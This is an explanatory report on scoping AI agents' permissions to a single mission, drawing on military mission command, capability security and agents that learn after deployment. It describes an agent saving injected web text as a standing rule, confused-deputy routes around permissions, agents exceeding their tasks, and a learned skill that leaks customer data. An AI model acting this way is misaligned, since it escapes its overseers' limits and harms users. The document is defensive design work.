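# Mission-scoped permissions for AI agents that keep learning after deployment

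## What a mission-scoped permission is, and what changes when the agent learns

A mission-scoped permission authorizes an AI agent to act for one approved task and lapses when the task ends. An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files, call online services and send messages. Users have to decide how much an agent may do, and they used to make that decision about a fairly stable product. Many agents now keep notes, acquire skills and rearrange their own work during use, so an agent that a user approved on Monday can behave quite differently by Friday under the same permissions. Work on this problem draws on computer security, military doctrine about delegating to subordinates, and the safety of machine-learning systems that keep learning.

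### One grant, three changes

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that a developer has authorized to find out why a software test fails. The paper names three ways the agent may then change. It may save a tool's output as a standing rule for later work, replace a routine that runs tests on the developer's machine with one that calls a service over the network, or hand the next phase of the job to a second agent that releases software. Suppose all three happen in sequence during a session that began with access to the code repository, the network and the developer's stored credentials. The changed agent still has that access, and the release agent may inherit it, even though the developer evaluated only the original agent.

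This can happen without an attacker, since each step could be a reasonable way to get the job done. Saving the tool's output is the step most open to abuse, because the output can contain text that a stranger put on a web page or in a file. Once the agent has saved that text as a rule, it can affect unrelated work.

Zhang and Zhang define an *agent* as a model together with its *harness*, the software around the model: instructions, planning loop, memory, tools, skills and links to other agents. They include the harness deliberately. Someone who looked only at the model in the example would find no change, because its weights, the numbers learned in training, are the same at the end as at the beginning.

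A *mission* is an approved task with a purpose, limits and an end, such as finding the cause of a particular failure in one repository and then stopping. The *grant* is the developer's authorization for that mission. A *permission* covers a single kind of action that the surrounding system will let the agent take on a resource, such as reading the repository's files. Anthropic's Claude apps, for example, let users set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". *Authority* is the full set of effects that the surrounding system currently permits the agent to cause on the user's behalf.

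An agent's *reachable effects* are everything it can bring about with its permissions, directly or through other programs. They may go well beyond what the list of permissions suggests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, gives the example of a prompt that asks to run `python3 setup.py`. The prompt looks routine, but a user who approves it approves whatever code the script contains. Lecture slides from UT Austin make a similar point about a grading program that calls a university's course-management system. Because the program makes the call, rather than one of the agent's tools, no permission rule applies to it. When the agent in the running example replaces the local test routine with the networked one, its reachable effects grow, even though the wording of its permission to "run the test routine" stays the same.

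### A fixed rule and a task-level constraint

A program can apply a fixed rule such as "never use the network" without knowing anything about the task, and the rule's meaning stays the same however much the agent learns. But the rule also blocks harmless actions. If the test fails because the machine has an outdated library, the agent can't fetch the current version to check. A task-level constraint such as "use only what this diagnosis needs, until it is done" would cover fetching the library but not a release, and would expire with the diagnosis. However, some person or program has to judge what the diagnosis needs and when it is over.

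It also matters where the developer writes the rule. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, distinguishes instructions from settings. The model reads instruction files and saved notes as context and may not follow them, while the client software enforces the rules in the settings whatever the model decides. A developer can put "never use the network" in either place. The task-level constraint fits easily only into the instructions, because the settings cover tools, commands and file paths and have no entry for "what a diagnosis needs".

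Some products already use task-level grants written in ordinary language. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lets users write "standing orders". A sample order authorizes the agent to compile data, generate a weekly status report and deliver it to stakeholders every Friday at 4 pm. Standing orders can also state which steps need human sign-off and when the agent should stop and ask for help. They are close to missions, but the agent loads them as an instruction file at the start of each session. A scheduled job handles the timing, while much of the rest depends on how the agent interprets the file.

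An agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task. Several of the software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do without leaving the workspace they had been given access to.

### What can change after release, and where it already does

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, lists what an agent can update from its own experience: the model's weights, memory entries, tool definitions, workflows and libraries of skills (reusable instructions or code for a type of task). *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) adds the subagents to which an agent delegates. Chen and colleagues call an agent "self-evolving" only if it makes such updates inside its own operating loop, so an agent that only searches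 a fixed set of documents does not qualify. Commercial products support these kinds of updates very unevenly.

Memory is the most developed form of learning after deployment. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a post by a start-up that trains agents to use notes, calls text memory (notes, wikis and skill files) the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. Claude Code takes such notes by default. The agent decides what to save, typically build commands, debugging insights and workflow habits. The harness then loads the notes, up to a size limit, at the start of every later session. The saved rule in the running example would be an ordinary entry. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming", which reorganizes the agent's memory and corrects mistakes in it. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese summary of that research,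 describes a test in which Claude, playing a Pokémon game, recorded a building's position wrongly. Claude, whose weights did not change during the test, kept falling into the same trap until a round of dreaming checked the note against the original logs.

Notes of this kind matter more the longer an agent runs. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents with no planned end. These agents wake for an event, work, save what they will need and go back to sleep. A permission granted to such an agent can stay in force while the agent revises its memory many times.

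Skills are in commercial use too. *Learning agent skills from production traces*, by Komma, Kim and colleagues, describes a Microsoft service that reads records of an agent's past runs and writes new skills from them. In the paper's example, a retail agent promised a customer a full $33 refund, although its instructions imposed a $5 fee on cancellations after two hours. Other runs from the same week contained the same error, so the service wrote a section on cancellations. The service never attaches a skill to a working agent by itself. The developer reads the skill, decides whether to use it, and can go back to the previous version. Microsoft's broader optimizer, which proposes changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model, was still in preview in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

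A released model's weights typically stay fixed, as Chen and colleagues observe, but Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions to the model's work into a training signal, adjusts the weights, tests the result and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor makes these updates centrally, so no user's agent changes its own weights, but a developer could start a long session with one version of the model and finish it with another.

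Models that change their own weights are still confined to research. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed its own failures, edited the weights behind them and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. Certification, rather than computing cost, may be what keeps such models out of products. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of certification as the main drawback of learning in deployment, because a model's benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests all refer to one set of weights, and after an update they describe a model that is no longer in use.

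Agents that redesign their own tools, workflow and delegation are also mostly experimental. Shajari cites Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, subagents, skills and memory as it works. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites ASPIRE, an NVIDIA research system that writes robot skills from its own experience and keeps those that pass testing. It raised success on unfamiliar long tasks from 4% to 31% with no human involved, but the published version has no permission boundary. Plain delegation is already in use in Claude Code, which hands work to subagents that can keep their own notes.

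### Able to, equipped to, allowed to

Learning can alter three things that are easily confused. Zhang and Zhang call them competence (what the agent can infer or plan), affordance (what actions the harness lets the agent express) and authority (what effects the surrounding system will permit). In the example, the saved rule affects competence, for better or worse, and the networked test routine adds an affordance. Neither is a reason for the developer's system to permit more. If the system does permit the network call, it does so because the original grant already covered it.

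Getting better at a job doesn't give an agent permission to do more of it. Chen and colleagues argue that an update's local success shows that it is useful but does not authorize its wider reuse. Qin and colleagues argue against relying on training alone, because alignment shapes what an agent will choose, whereas governance has to establish what it can do and who authorized it. An operator who has watched months of good behavior still can't show that a saved memory or a new skill hasn't widened the agent's authority unnoticed.

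A task's requirements can also change while the agent stays the same. In the example, moving from testing a repair to releasing it requires changing a copy of the software on a remote server, which no earlier step required. Zhang and Zhang stress that the model, the harness and the list of tools may be bit-for-bit identical before and after. Needs can also shrink, as when a local check replaces a networked one, or change in kind, as when one workable plan requires a local secret and another a remote service. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose owner authorized it based on assumptions about market volatility. A crash breaks those assumptions without changing the agent. A safeguard that monitors only changes in the agent would miss both the crash and the release.

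### Too broad or too narrow

A developer can make the grant broad enough to cover whatever the job might plausibly need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, places session permissions in Copilot CLI and Cursor's Auto-Run mode in this category because they require only one decision, at the start of the session. With a broad grant, work rarely has to stop, but every later version of the agent has all the authority that the first one received, whether or not the task still calls for it.

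A narrow grant would list the repository and the local test command. It works until the agent needs that newer library and has to either stop or ask. An agent that keeps finding new ways of working will ask often, and people handle frequent requests badly. Of the 16 participants in a user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The sample is small, and these were answers to a screening question, but the reports of trouble in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggest the same problem. Of those 290 reports, 80 involved automatically approved actions, and some users accept automatic approval because the alternative is hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't show how common this habit is among users in general. A user who keeps clicking to approve requests thus tends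 to turn a narrow grant into a broad one. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading those clicks as growing trust, because fatigue and deadlines produce them too.

Better design can reduce the burden of approving an agent's actions. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, reuses an earlier consent when a new action falls inside the same boundary. It let through 41.9% of tool calls this way, and its users chose permissions of limited scope 46.3% of the time, against 13.3% with the baseline prompts. Anthropic has reported 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when the agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where actions need no approval, though the benefit depends on correct configuration. Even with fewer prompts, an earlier permission may no longer fit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a study by Michael and Roesner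 of 21 proposed systems and 5 commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later context. When an agent keeps learning, the changes since the permission was set include changes in the agent itself.

Three traditions offer ways to draw the limit, and each has to avoid making it too broad or too narrow. Military mission command binds a subordinate to the purpose of an operation but leaves much of the method open, so an agent under it might fetch the library but should not start a release. Capability-based security limits a program to the permissions it holds, which it may pass on to another program but cannot widen. Research on safe continual learning limits the learning itself by specifying which changes an agent may undergo before someone has to approve it again.

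## The mission-command view: bound the agent by its purpose

Many Western militaries teach mission command, in which commanders explain the purpose of an operation so that subordinates who are out of reach can still act usefully when the plan no longer fits the situation. The idea suits an agent that learns, because permissions defined by a task's purpose don't have to change each time the agent finds a better way to do the task.

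### From Moltke to present doctrine

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces the method to Prussia's military reforms after Napoleon defeated its army at Jena. Officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and the reformers wanted them to be able to act on what they saw. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"), and the German army put it into its regulations in 1888. Moltke believed that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so commanders should issue only essential orders and leave tactical details to the officer on the spot. He also warned that commanders who keep intervening take on more of other people's work than they can do. A developer answering an agent's hundredth permission prompt has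 much the same problem.

That is the Army's own account, told in support of its doctrine. American field regulations from 1905 contain a similar idea, that an order should stress the object and leave the means open when its writer can't foresee the circumstances. The term "mission command" dates from the early 2000s. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) explains that by 2012 the Army was using the term for a philosophy, a staff function and a set of computer systems, which caused confusion. The 2019 edition of the doctrine brought back "command and control" as the general term for directing forces and kept "mission command" for one approach to it. That edition appears to be the latest.

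*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the doctrines of six Western militaries and reports that NATO has adopted mission command as the command philosophy of the whole alliance. The doctrines differ in ways that matter for machines. Australian doctrine from 2024 includes the method in the commander's statement of intent, whereas the American definition of intent covers only the purpose and the desired end state. Australia is also the only one of the six to list verification as a principle.

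### How the seven principles work together

The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. They depend on one another, and mission orders are the easiest to start with.

A *mission order* has the same five parts as any other Army order: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supplies and support), and command and signal (who is in charge and how to communicate). The difference is that the commander gives each unit a task and emphasizes the reason for it, without telling subordinates how to do it. The order includes only the coordination the units need and leaves out standard procedures, which everyone already knows.

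The most important part of the order is the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. The Army wants it to be a brief paragraph at most, which soldiers two levels down can remember, because they may need it when the rest of the order no longer applies. The stated purpose is broader than the reason for any single task, since it explains how the operation serves the larger plan. The intent also limits how far a subordinate may depart from the order.

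In March 1945 the U.S. VII Corps, under General J. Lawton Collins, was supposed to meet the Ninth Army near Paderborn to encircle the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. But German troops held Paderborn too strongly. Collins knew that the encirclement mattered more than the town, so he contacted the Ninth Army's commander and suggested meeting at Lippstadt, which lay between their forces. They linked up there on April 1 and trapped nearly 350,000 soldiers. Collins changed a specific instruction to achieve its purpose, and he agreed on the change with the neighboring commander it affected.

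The Army calls this kind of action *disciplined initiative*. Subordinates follow the plan until they realize it no longer fits. The Army requires them to act, rather than just allowing it, when that happens, when they have no orders, or when an unexpected threat or opportunity appears. If there is time, they report the new situation and recommend what to do. If they can't reach the commander, or would miss a brief opportunity by waiting, they must depart from their orders. They should first consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation. If they are unsure whether to ask or to act on such an opportunity, they should act, as long as they can stay within the commander's intent.

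Even in calmer conditions, the Army wants subordinates to report what they mean to do and then do it unless the commander refuses. A coding agent's approval prompt has the opposite default, since the agent waits until the user agrees.

The case for making initiative a duty is that waiting can do as much harm as a wrong decision. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) gives an example from Bosnia in March 1994, when French troops with the United Nations force near Bihac came under artillery fire. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes, but the UN Secretary-General's special representative had to authorize any strike and spent several hours seeking a political solution. When approval came, the mission was cancelled because of bad weather and difficulty finding the targets again. Many French soldiers were injured during the wait.

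The remaining principles explain when a commander can safely delegate this much. Subordinates have to be competent, and the U.S. Army expects commanders to keep reassessing their competence. Common training and doctrine give both sides a shared understanding, so the commander can state the intent in a single paragraph and leave a lot unsaid. Subordinates also have to trust that their commander will back them after an honest mistake, or they will wait for instructions, so the commander has to accept some risk. But a subordinate who acts outside the intent or keeps making the same mistake can't expect support. An AI agent has no career to protect, so fear of blame is a smaller problem. Competence and shared understanding matter at least as much as they do with people, and both may change as the agent learns.

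### What the commander keeps

Commanders identify in advance the decisions that only they may make, and they choose how tightly to control the rest. The U.S. Army tells them to allow as much freedom as the acceptable level of risk permits. The factors they should weigh include the enemy, the terrain, the time available, the unit's training, the need for coordination and any legal or ethical ambiguity. The right level of control can change within one operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, so the commander plans them closely, while the plan for fighting on the ground can be looser. A developer could likewise give a coding agent a lot of freedom to look for a fault and very little once the work touches a shared server.

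Mission command doctrine sets hard limits as well as a purpose. Soldiers have to obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, which govern the use of force, even when a violation might seem useful. Units have assigned areas of operation. In the U.S. Air Force, subordinates can't accept more risk than their superior allows, and a superior may grant authority temporarily or only under certain conditions.

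Some limits are meant to move, though. Commanders draw checkpoints and phase lines (lines on a map for coordinating movement) partly so that units have common reference points when they need to depart from the plan. A subordinate has to know which limits exist for coordination and which are fixed. Experienced officers learn much of this from training, but an agent would need it spelled out.

The Air Force also warns that subordinates with too little authority to do the job may be tempted to exceed it, and that those with more than the job requires may produce chaotic, uncoordinated operations.

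Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Subordinates answer to the commander for how they use their authority, but the commander remains responsible for the result because he or she chose the subordinate, decided how much to delegate, wrote the intent and has a duty to supervise. If responsibility moved down the chain with authority, a commander could escape blame for a reckless operation by delegating it. The argument is even stronger for software, because nobody can punish it. A developer who gives a coding agent broad permissions is still responsible for how the agent uses them.

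The U.S. Air Force notes that commanders who take the blame for things they couldn't reasonably control tend to protect themselves by withholding authority. A company that blames its developers for every mistake an agent makes can likewise expect them to give agents very narrow permissions.

### A mission order for the coding agent

A developer could write the following order for the agent that is investigating a failed test.

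> *Situation.* The invoice-total test in the billing repository has failed since Tuesday. Two colleagues are changing the same code this week. *Purpose.* The team needs to know the cause to decide whether Friday's release is safe. *End state.* A colleague can reproduce the failure from your written explanation, and you have not changed the shared code. The mission ends when you deliver the explanation, or at 5 pm on Thursday if you haven't found the cause. *Fixed limits.* You may read this repository, run its tests on this machine and download public packages. Do not use stored credentials, and do not send code or data anywhere. *Flexible limit.* Keep each test run under ten minutes. If you need longer, take it and tell me. *Reserved decisions.* I decide on any change to shared code, any release, any work for another agent and any rule you want to save for later missions. *If the plan fails.*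 Find another way within the fixed limits and report it. If you can't go on without crossing a fixed limit or making a reserved decision, stop, ask me and wait for my answer.

The statement of purpose affects what the agent should do. Suppose the agent finds that the test contains an error. If its only instruction were to "find out why the test fails", it would be finished. But it knows from the statement of purpose that the team still has to decide about a release, so it should also check whether the invoices are correct.

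The order covers all three changes in Zhang and Zhang's example. Saving a tool's output as a standing rule and handing the work to a release agent are both reserved decisions. A test routine that sends the code to an online service would cross a fixed limit. A faster routine that runs on the developer's machine would need no new permission, even if the agent had just invented it. The main advantage of bounding an agent by its purpose is that the agent can improve its methods without interrupting anyone.

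The order is stricter than Army doctrine in making the agent wait. An officer who can't reach the commander may have to act at once, before an opportunity passes, but the agent can wait because the failed test can be dealt with later. A developer might let an agent act without waiting if it protects a network during an attack.

All of this assumes the agent will follow the order. Settings can enforce some of the fixed limits, but the purpose and end state are instructions, which the model may misread or ignore.

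### Objections from inside the military

The U.S. military has had trouble following its own doctrine. In a 2019 U.S. Army article, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the command responsible for training and doctrine, acknowledged that many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice differed so much from principle, a problem the article calls a "say-do gap". General Mark Milley, the Army's chief of staff, said the Army preached mission command without necessarily practicing it day to day. Senior leaders partly blamed years of mandatory training, which had left junior leaders with few chances to lead. The U.S. Air Force says it similarly promoted decentralized execution for decades while centralizing much of its organization.

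The Army responded by clarifying the doctrine and encouraging units to practice it in routine work. Townsend and other leaders admitted that changing the culture would take time. The gap suggests that a well-written order achieves little without the training and trust that the doctrine assumes, though it doesn't show that mission command fails when people use it properly. A developer who has just installed an agent has had little opportunity to build that training and trust.

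In *The Trouble with Mission Command* (2017), Andrew Hill, then a professor at the U.S. Army War College, and Heath Niemi, an Army colonel, object to the doctrine itself. They argue that it begins with a preference for pushing decisions down the hierarchy, when the decision should go to whoever understands the situation best and can act in time, whether that is an officer at the front or a staff officer far away.

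Hill and Niemi first dispute the history. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple, a small infantry unit, depended on soldiers keeping formation and couldn't have worked if parts of them had made independent decisions. Later armies also gained from tighter control when they learned to mass musket fire. Hill and Niemi conclude that both centralized and decentralized control can work, depending on technology and circumstances.

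Their other argument is that mission command made sense when distant commanders knew little about a battle, but sensors and communications now give headquarters a much better view, sometimes better than the view from the front. Good judgment remains rare, and giving more people the freedom to decide doesn't make them better at it. Subordinates given the same intent will act differently because some understand the situation better than others. Hill and Niemi also expect automation to move meaningful control up the chain of command, because machines that coordinate at high speed leave little room for a junior officer to intervene.

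Their alternative, "flexive command", has commanders ask how fast decisions must be, how complex the problems are, how difficult it is to communicate and what failure would mean strategically and politically. The Bihac case looks less clear under this approach. The delay was damaging, but an air strike by a peacekeeping force has political consequences that a pilot is poorly placed to judge.

The 2019 edition of the U.S. Army's manual partly answers this criticism. It defines mission command as decentralized execution "appropriate to the situation" and allows much tighter control when units have to act in close coordination. It still tells commanders to grant as much freedom as risk permits, so the preference that Hill and Niemi criticize remains in a weaker form.

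Their questions are useful for the coding agent because the answers differ from one decision to another. The developer is usually easy to reach, which weakens the main battlefield argument for delegation, but the agent makes far more small decisions than the developer could review. After an hour of reading code, the agent may understand the failed test better than the developer does, while the developer knows how much harm a bad release would do. It would be sensible to let the agent choose how to investigate and leave the release to the developer, as the sample order does.

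### Mission command for machines

Hepworth and colleagues want to apply mission command to military robots. They argue against relying on "meaningful human control", a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons, which they define as direct human oversight with the ability to intervene. An enemy can jam the communications this oversight needs, and constant supervision gives up much of the speed that makes the machines useful. They instead propose "meaningful human command", a term from a 2023 paper by Devitt. A human commander would set the intent and the limits and remain accountable, while the machine chose how to act within them. They judge that a machine can meet every principle they examined except mutual trust.

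A fictional evacuation illustrates the idea. A soldier is badly wounded where aircraft can't reach, so the commander entrusts the soldier to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that is partly under cover. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves partway through.

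Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and for a human driver it probably would be. The vehicle did well if the 5% was a point at which to report, but if it was a ceiling, the vehicle exceeded it because nobody was there to object. They describe the 5% as both a trigger for consultation and an allowable limit, an ambiguity that an order for a machine should avoid. Giving an agent more freedom when communication fails also means that it has the most freedom when nobody can correct it.

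At the end of the story, after delivering the soldier, the vehicle analyzes its own performance so that it can improve its systems. But trainers had evaluated and certified it for such missions months earlier. The next commander may therefore give the same kind of order to a vehicle that has changed since its certification.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the software. They argue that human approval of a final strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets, but that requiring approval for each earlier step would make the system too slow. They therefore want designers to translate the intent into constraints and numerical weights that influence every decision. Parts of the system's behavior that should change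 slowly, such as its objectives and policy limits, would stay in place, while the weights would strengthen or dampen its quick reactions according to the circumstances. The article reports no tests. Translating the intent is the hard part, because someone has to decide what number represents "keep the casualty hidden, but don't take too long".

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2026 version says models should use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, which is close to the point where the Army expects disciplined initiative to begin.

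Judgment of this kind is difficult to test. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. In one of their scenarios, a system changes the priorities of military units as a situation develops. New intelligence might justify the change, or the system might have misread the commander's intent. Both can produce the same output, and testers have no accepted criterion for telling sound adaptation from a drifting objective. Similarly, a tester can check whether the coding agent used a stored credential, but it is much harder to tell whether it abandoned a line of inquiry because the evidence pointed elsewhere or because it misunderstood what the team needed to know.

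## The capability view: bound the agent by the permissions it holds

In capability-based security, a program can act on a resource only if it holds a *capability*, a special kind of reference to that resource that serves as a permission. (AI researchers often use the same word for something a model is able to do.) A mission order works only if the agent follows it, but a capability system works without the agent's cooperation, because the surrounding software blocks any action for which the agent holds no capability.

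### A reference that is also a permission

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999), who built an operating system on this idea, describe a capability as an object paired with permissions on that object. Programs can't forge this pair, which protects the object, but they can pass it to one another to grant those permissions.

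The operating system keeps a list of each running program's capabilities where the program can't edit it. One entry might point to a code repository and allow reading. To read a file there, the program selects that entry and the system performs the read. The program can't open a file by name alone; it needs a capability that covers the file. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) lists the ways a program can come to hold a capability: it has the capability from the start, it creates the resource itself, its creator gives it the capability, or another program that holds the capability passes it on.

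Most familiar systems use *access control lists* instead. Each file has a list of the people who may use it, and when a program asks to open the file, the system checks whether the program's user is on the list. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare this to a door that opens when it recognizes a visitor. They call it *ambient authority* when a program uses its access without having to select it.

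Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in ways that the table textbooks often use to compare them doesn't show, because it records permissions at only one moment. The table has programs or people down the side and resources across the top, so a column is an access list and a row is a list of capabilities. An access list has to name whoever may use the resource, so administrators name things that rarely change, such as user accounts, and every program a developer starts then runs with the developer's permissions. In a capability system, each running program has its own list. That has been possible since the 1960s, when Dennis and Van Horn designed their Supervisor, which Miller and colleagues count among the pure capability systems.

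Coding agents mostly don't follow what Saltzer and Schroeder call *least privilege*, the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents to operating systems, coding agents by 2026 ran with the developer's full privileges.

Two of their other principles matter for an agent that learns. One is to list what is allowed and refuse everything else. If the developer leaves something off that list, the agent fails at a task and the developer soon finds out, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed until the agent takes the missing action. An agent that keeps inventing methods will find more of those gaps. The other principle, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check every access and to be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may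 have changed since.

### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story that Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calls "nearly true". It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about how people used the programming language to a file in SYSX called STAT. To let the compiler write to STAT, Tymshare licensed it to write to any file in SYSX.

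The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user who had come across that name gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy describes problems with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to put it elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some users might have legitimate access to SYSX. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when the programmers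 wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the license.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's permission to write the debugging output and the company's permission to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

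With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX, and the user would have supplied a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user with no capability for BILL couldn't have supplied one, and the compiler wouldn't have had one either. Ordinary systems can do some of this too. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives a Unix version in which a separate launcher program opens the debugging file and hands the open file to the compiler.

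A coding agent is in much the same position as the compiler, but more parties influence what it does. It works for the developer, reads files that strangers wrote and follows notes from earlier missions. If it also holds the developer's credentials, a sentence in a downloaded file can direct it to something that only the developer's permission can open, much as the name BILL did with the compiler. Giving each request its own permission would help, but may not be enough. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can still become a confused deputy if it tries all its permissions until one works, as an agent does when it uses whichever available permission gets the job done.

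### Passing permissions on and taking them back

*Attenuation* means making a weaker capability from one a program already holds and passing on the weaker one. Suppose the coding agent may read and write the whole repository and starts a subagent to search the logs. It can give the subagent permission only to read the log folder. The subagent can pass on that permission, or a narrower one, to a helper of its own. No agent in the chain can widen the permission it received.

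Capabilities can also limit who may receive a permission. In the design that Miller and colleagues defend, a program needs a capability even to contact another program. To give a second program access to the repository, the agent must hold capabilities for both the repository and that program. If the developer never gives the agent a capability for the release agent, and the agent can't reach it through an intermediary, the handover in Zhang and Zhang's example can't take place.

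Taking a permission back requires some preparation. The developer gives the agent a capability for a *forwarder*, a small program that relays requests to the repository, and keeps the switch that controls it. When the mission ends, the developer turns the forwarder off. The agent still has its capability, but neither it nor any copy the agent gave to a subagent can be used to reach the repository. This suits a mission-scoped grant well, because one switch ends access for the whole chain of delegation. Turning off the forwarder can't make the agent forget what it has already read, or remove what it has saved in its notes.

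Redell described forwarders in 1974, but later researchers still published arguments that capability systems can't revoke access or stop it from spreading. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) attributes this to a method of analysis that considered only how references were arranged and overlooked what a program in the middle, such as a forwarder, does with the requests it receives.

Jerry Leichter complained that the 2003 paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model (quoted in Frantz, 2015, a mailing-list reply also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*). He has a point, because the answer depends on which version of the model a system uses. Miller and colleagues accept that both objections hold if capabilities are like keys that anyone may copy and give to anyone else.

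Many online services give agents an access token, a string of characters that lets whoever has it use the service. In a system that doesn't distinguish capabilities from ordinary data, a capability can go wherever data can go. An agent that can read its own token could therefore save it in a note, where the agent on the next mission would find it. It is safer for the harness to keep the token and let the model refer to it by a label.

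### How effects can grow while permissions stay the same

An agent can cause actions that it has no permission to take itself. Suppose an agent has no permission to email customers but may add rows to a database, and a billing program emails the customer named in each new row. The agent can then cause an email to be sent by adding a row.

Miller distinguishes "permission" from "authority", which he describes as "the Ability to Cause Effects". Authority in this sense corresponds to an agent's reachable effects, not to authority as Zhang and Zhang define it. (In 2003, Miller and colleagues used the word to mean access to a resource.) Miller therefore argues for least *authority*. *Miller (2006) Robust Composition*, a reading note on his dissertation, explains that this extends least privilege by accounting for how privileges connect into webs.

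Reachable effects are harder to check than permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether someone called O'Hara could get access to a certain file. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on.

These definitions suggest how learning affects what an agent can do, though these authors did not test this inference. Let *P* be the agent's permissions, and let *E(P)* be everything any program could bring about with *P* while the programs around it stay the same. A particular version of the agent knows how to bring about only part of *E(P)*. Learning can enlarge that part without adding anything to *P*. *E(P)* itself grows only if someone adds a permission or a surrounding program changes, as it might if that program is also a learning agent.

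Suppose the coding agent may read the repository and its error logs, and may search a public website for software packages. Both permissions look harmless, because reading sends nothing out and a search for a package name reveals very little. The agent then discovers that it finds faulty packages faster if it pastes the whole error message into the search box, and it saves this as a skill. But the error messages in this repository contain customers' names and the amounts they owe. From then on, the agent sends a customer's details to an outside company whenever it investigates one of these errors, even though nobody has changed a permission and there is no attacker.

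The developer could prevent this by withdrawing either permission, but the agent needs both for its work. It would be more precise to restrict where information may go, such as by banning the agent from sending anything from the logs to the package site.

### What withholding a permission can and can't do

An agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. If the coding agent has no way to reach the release server, directly or through another program, it can't release the software, even if it has misread its order, saved a malicious note or found a persuasive argument for releasing early. The developer doesn't need to predict how the agent will reason, which is especially useful when its reasoning may be different next week.

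Experiments by Qin and colleagues support putting the limit outside the model. When they taught agents to refuse what an operator had forbidden, the agents became vaguely cautious instead of learning the operator's specific rule. This happened with both small open models and frontier systems.

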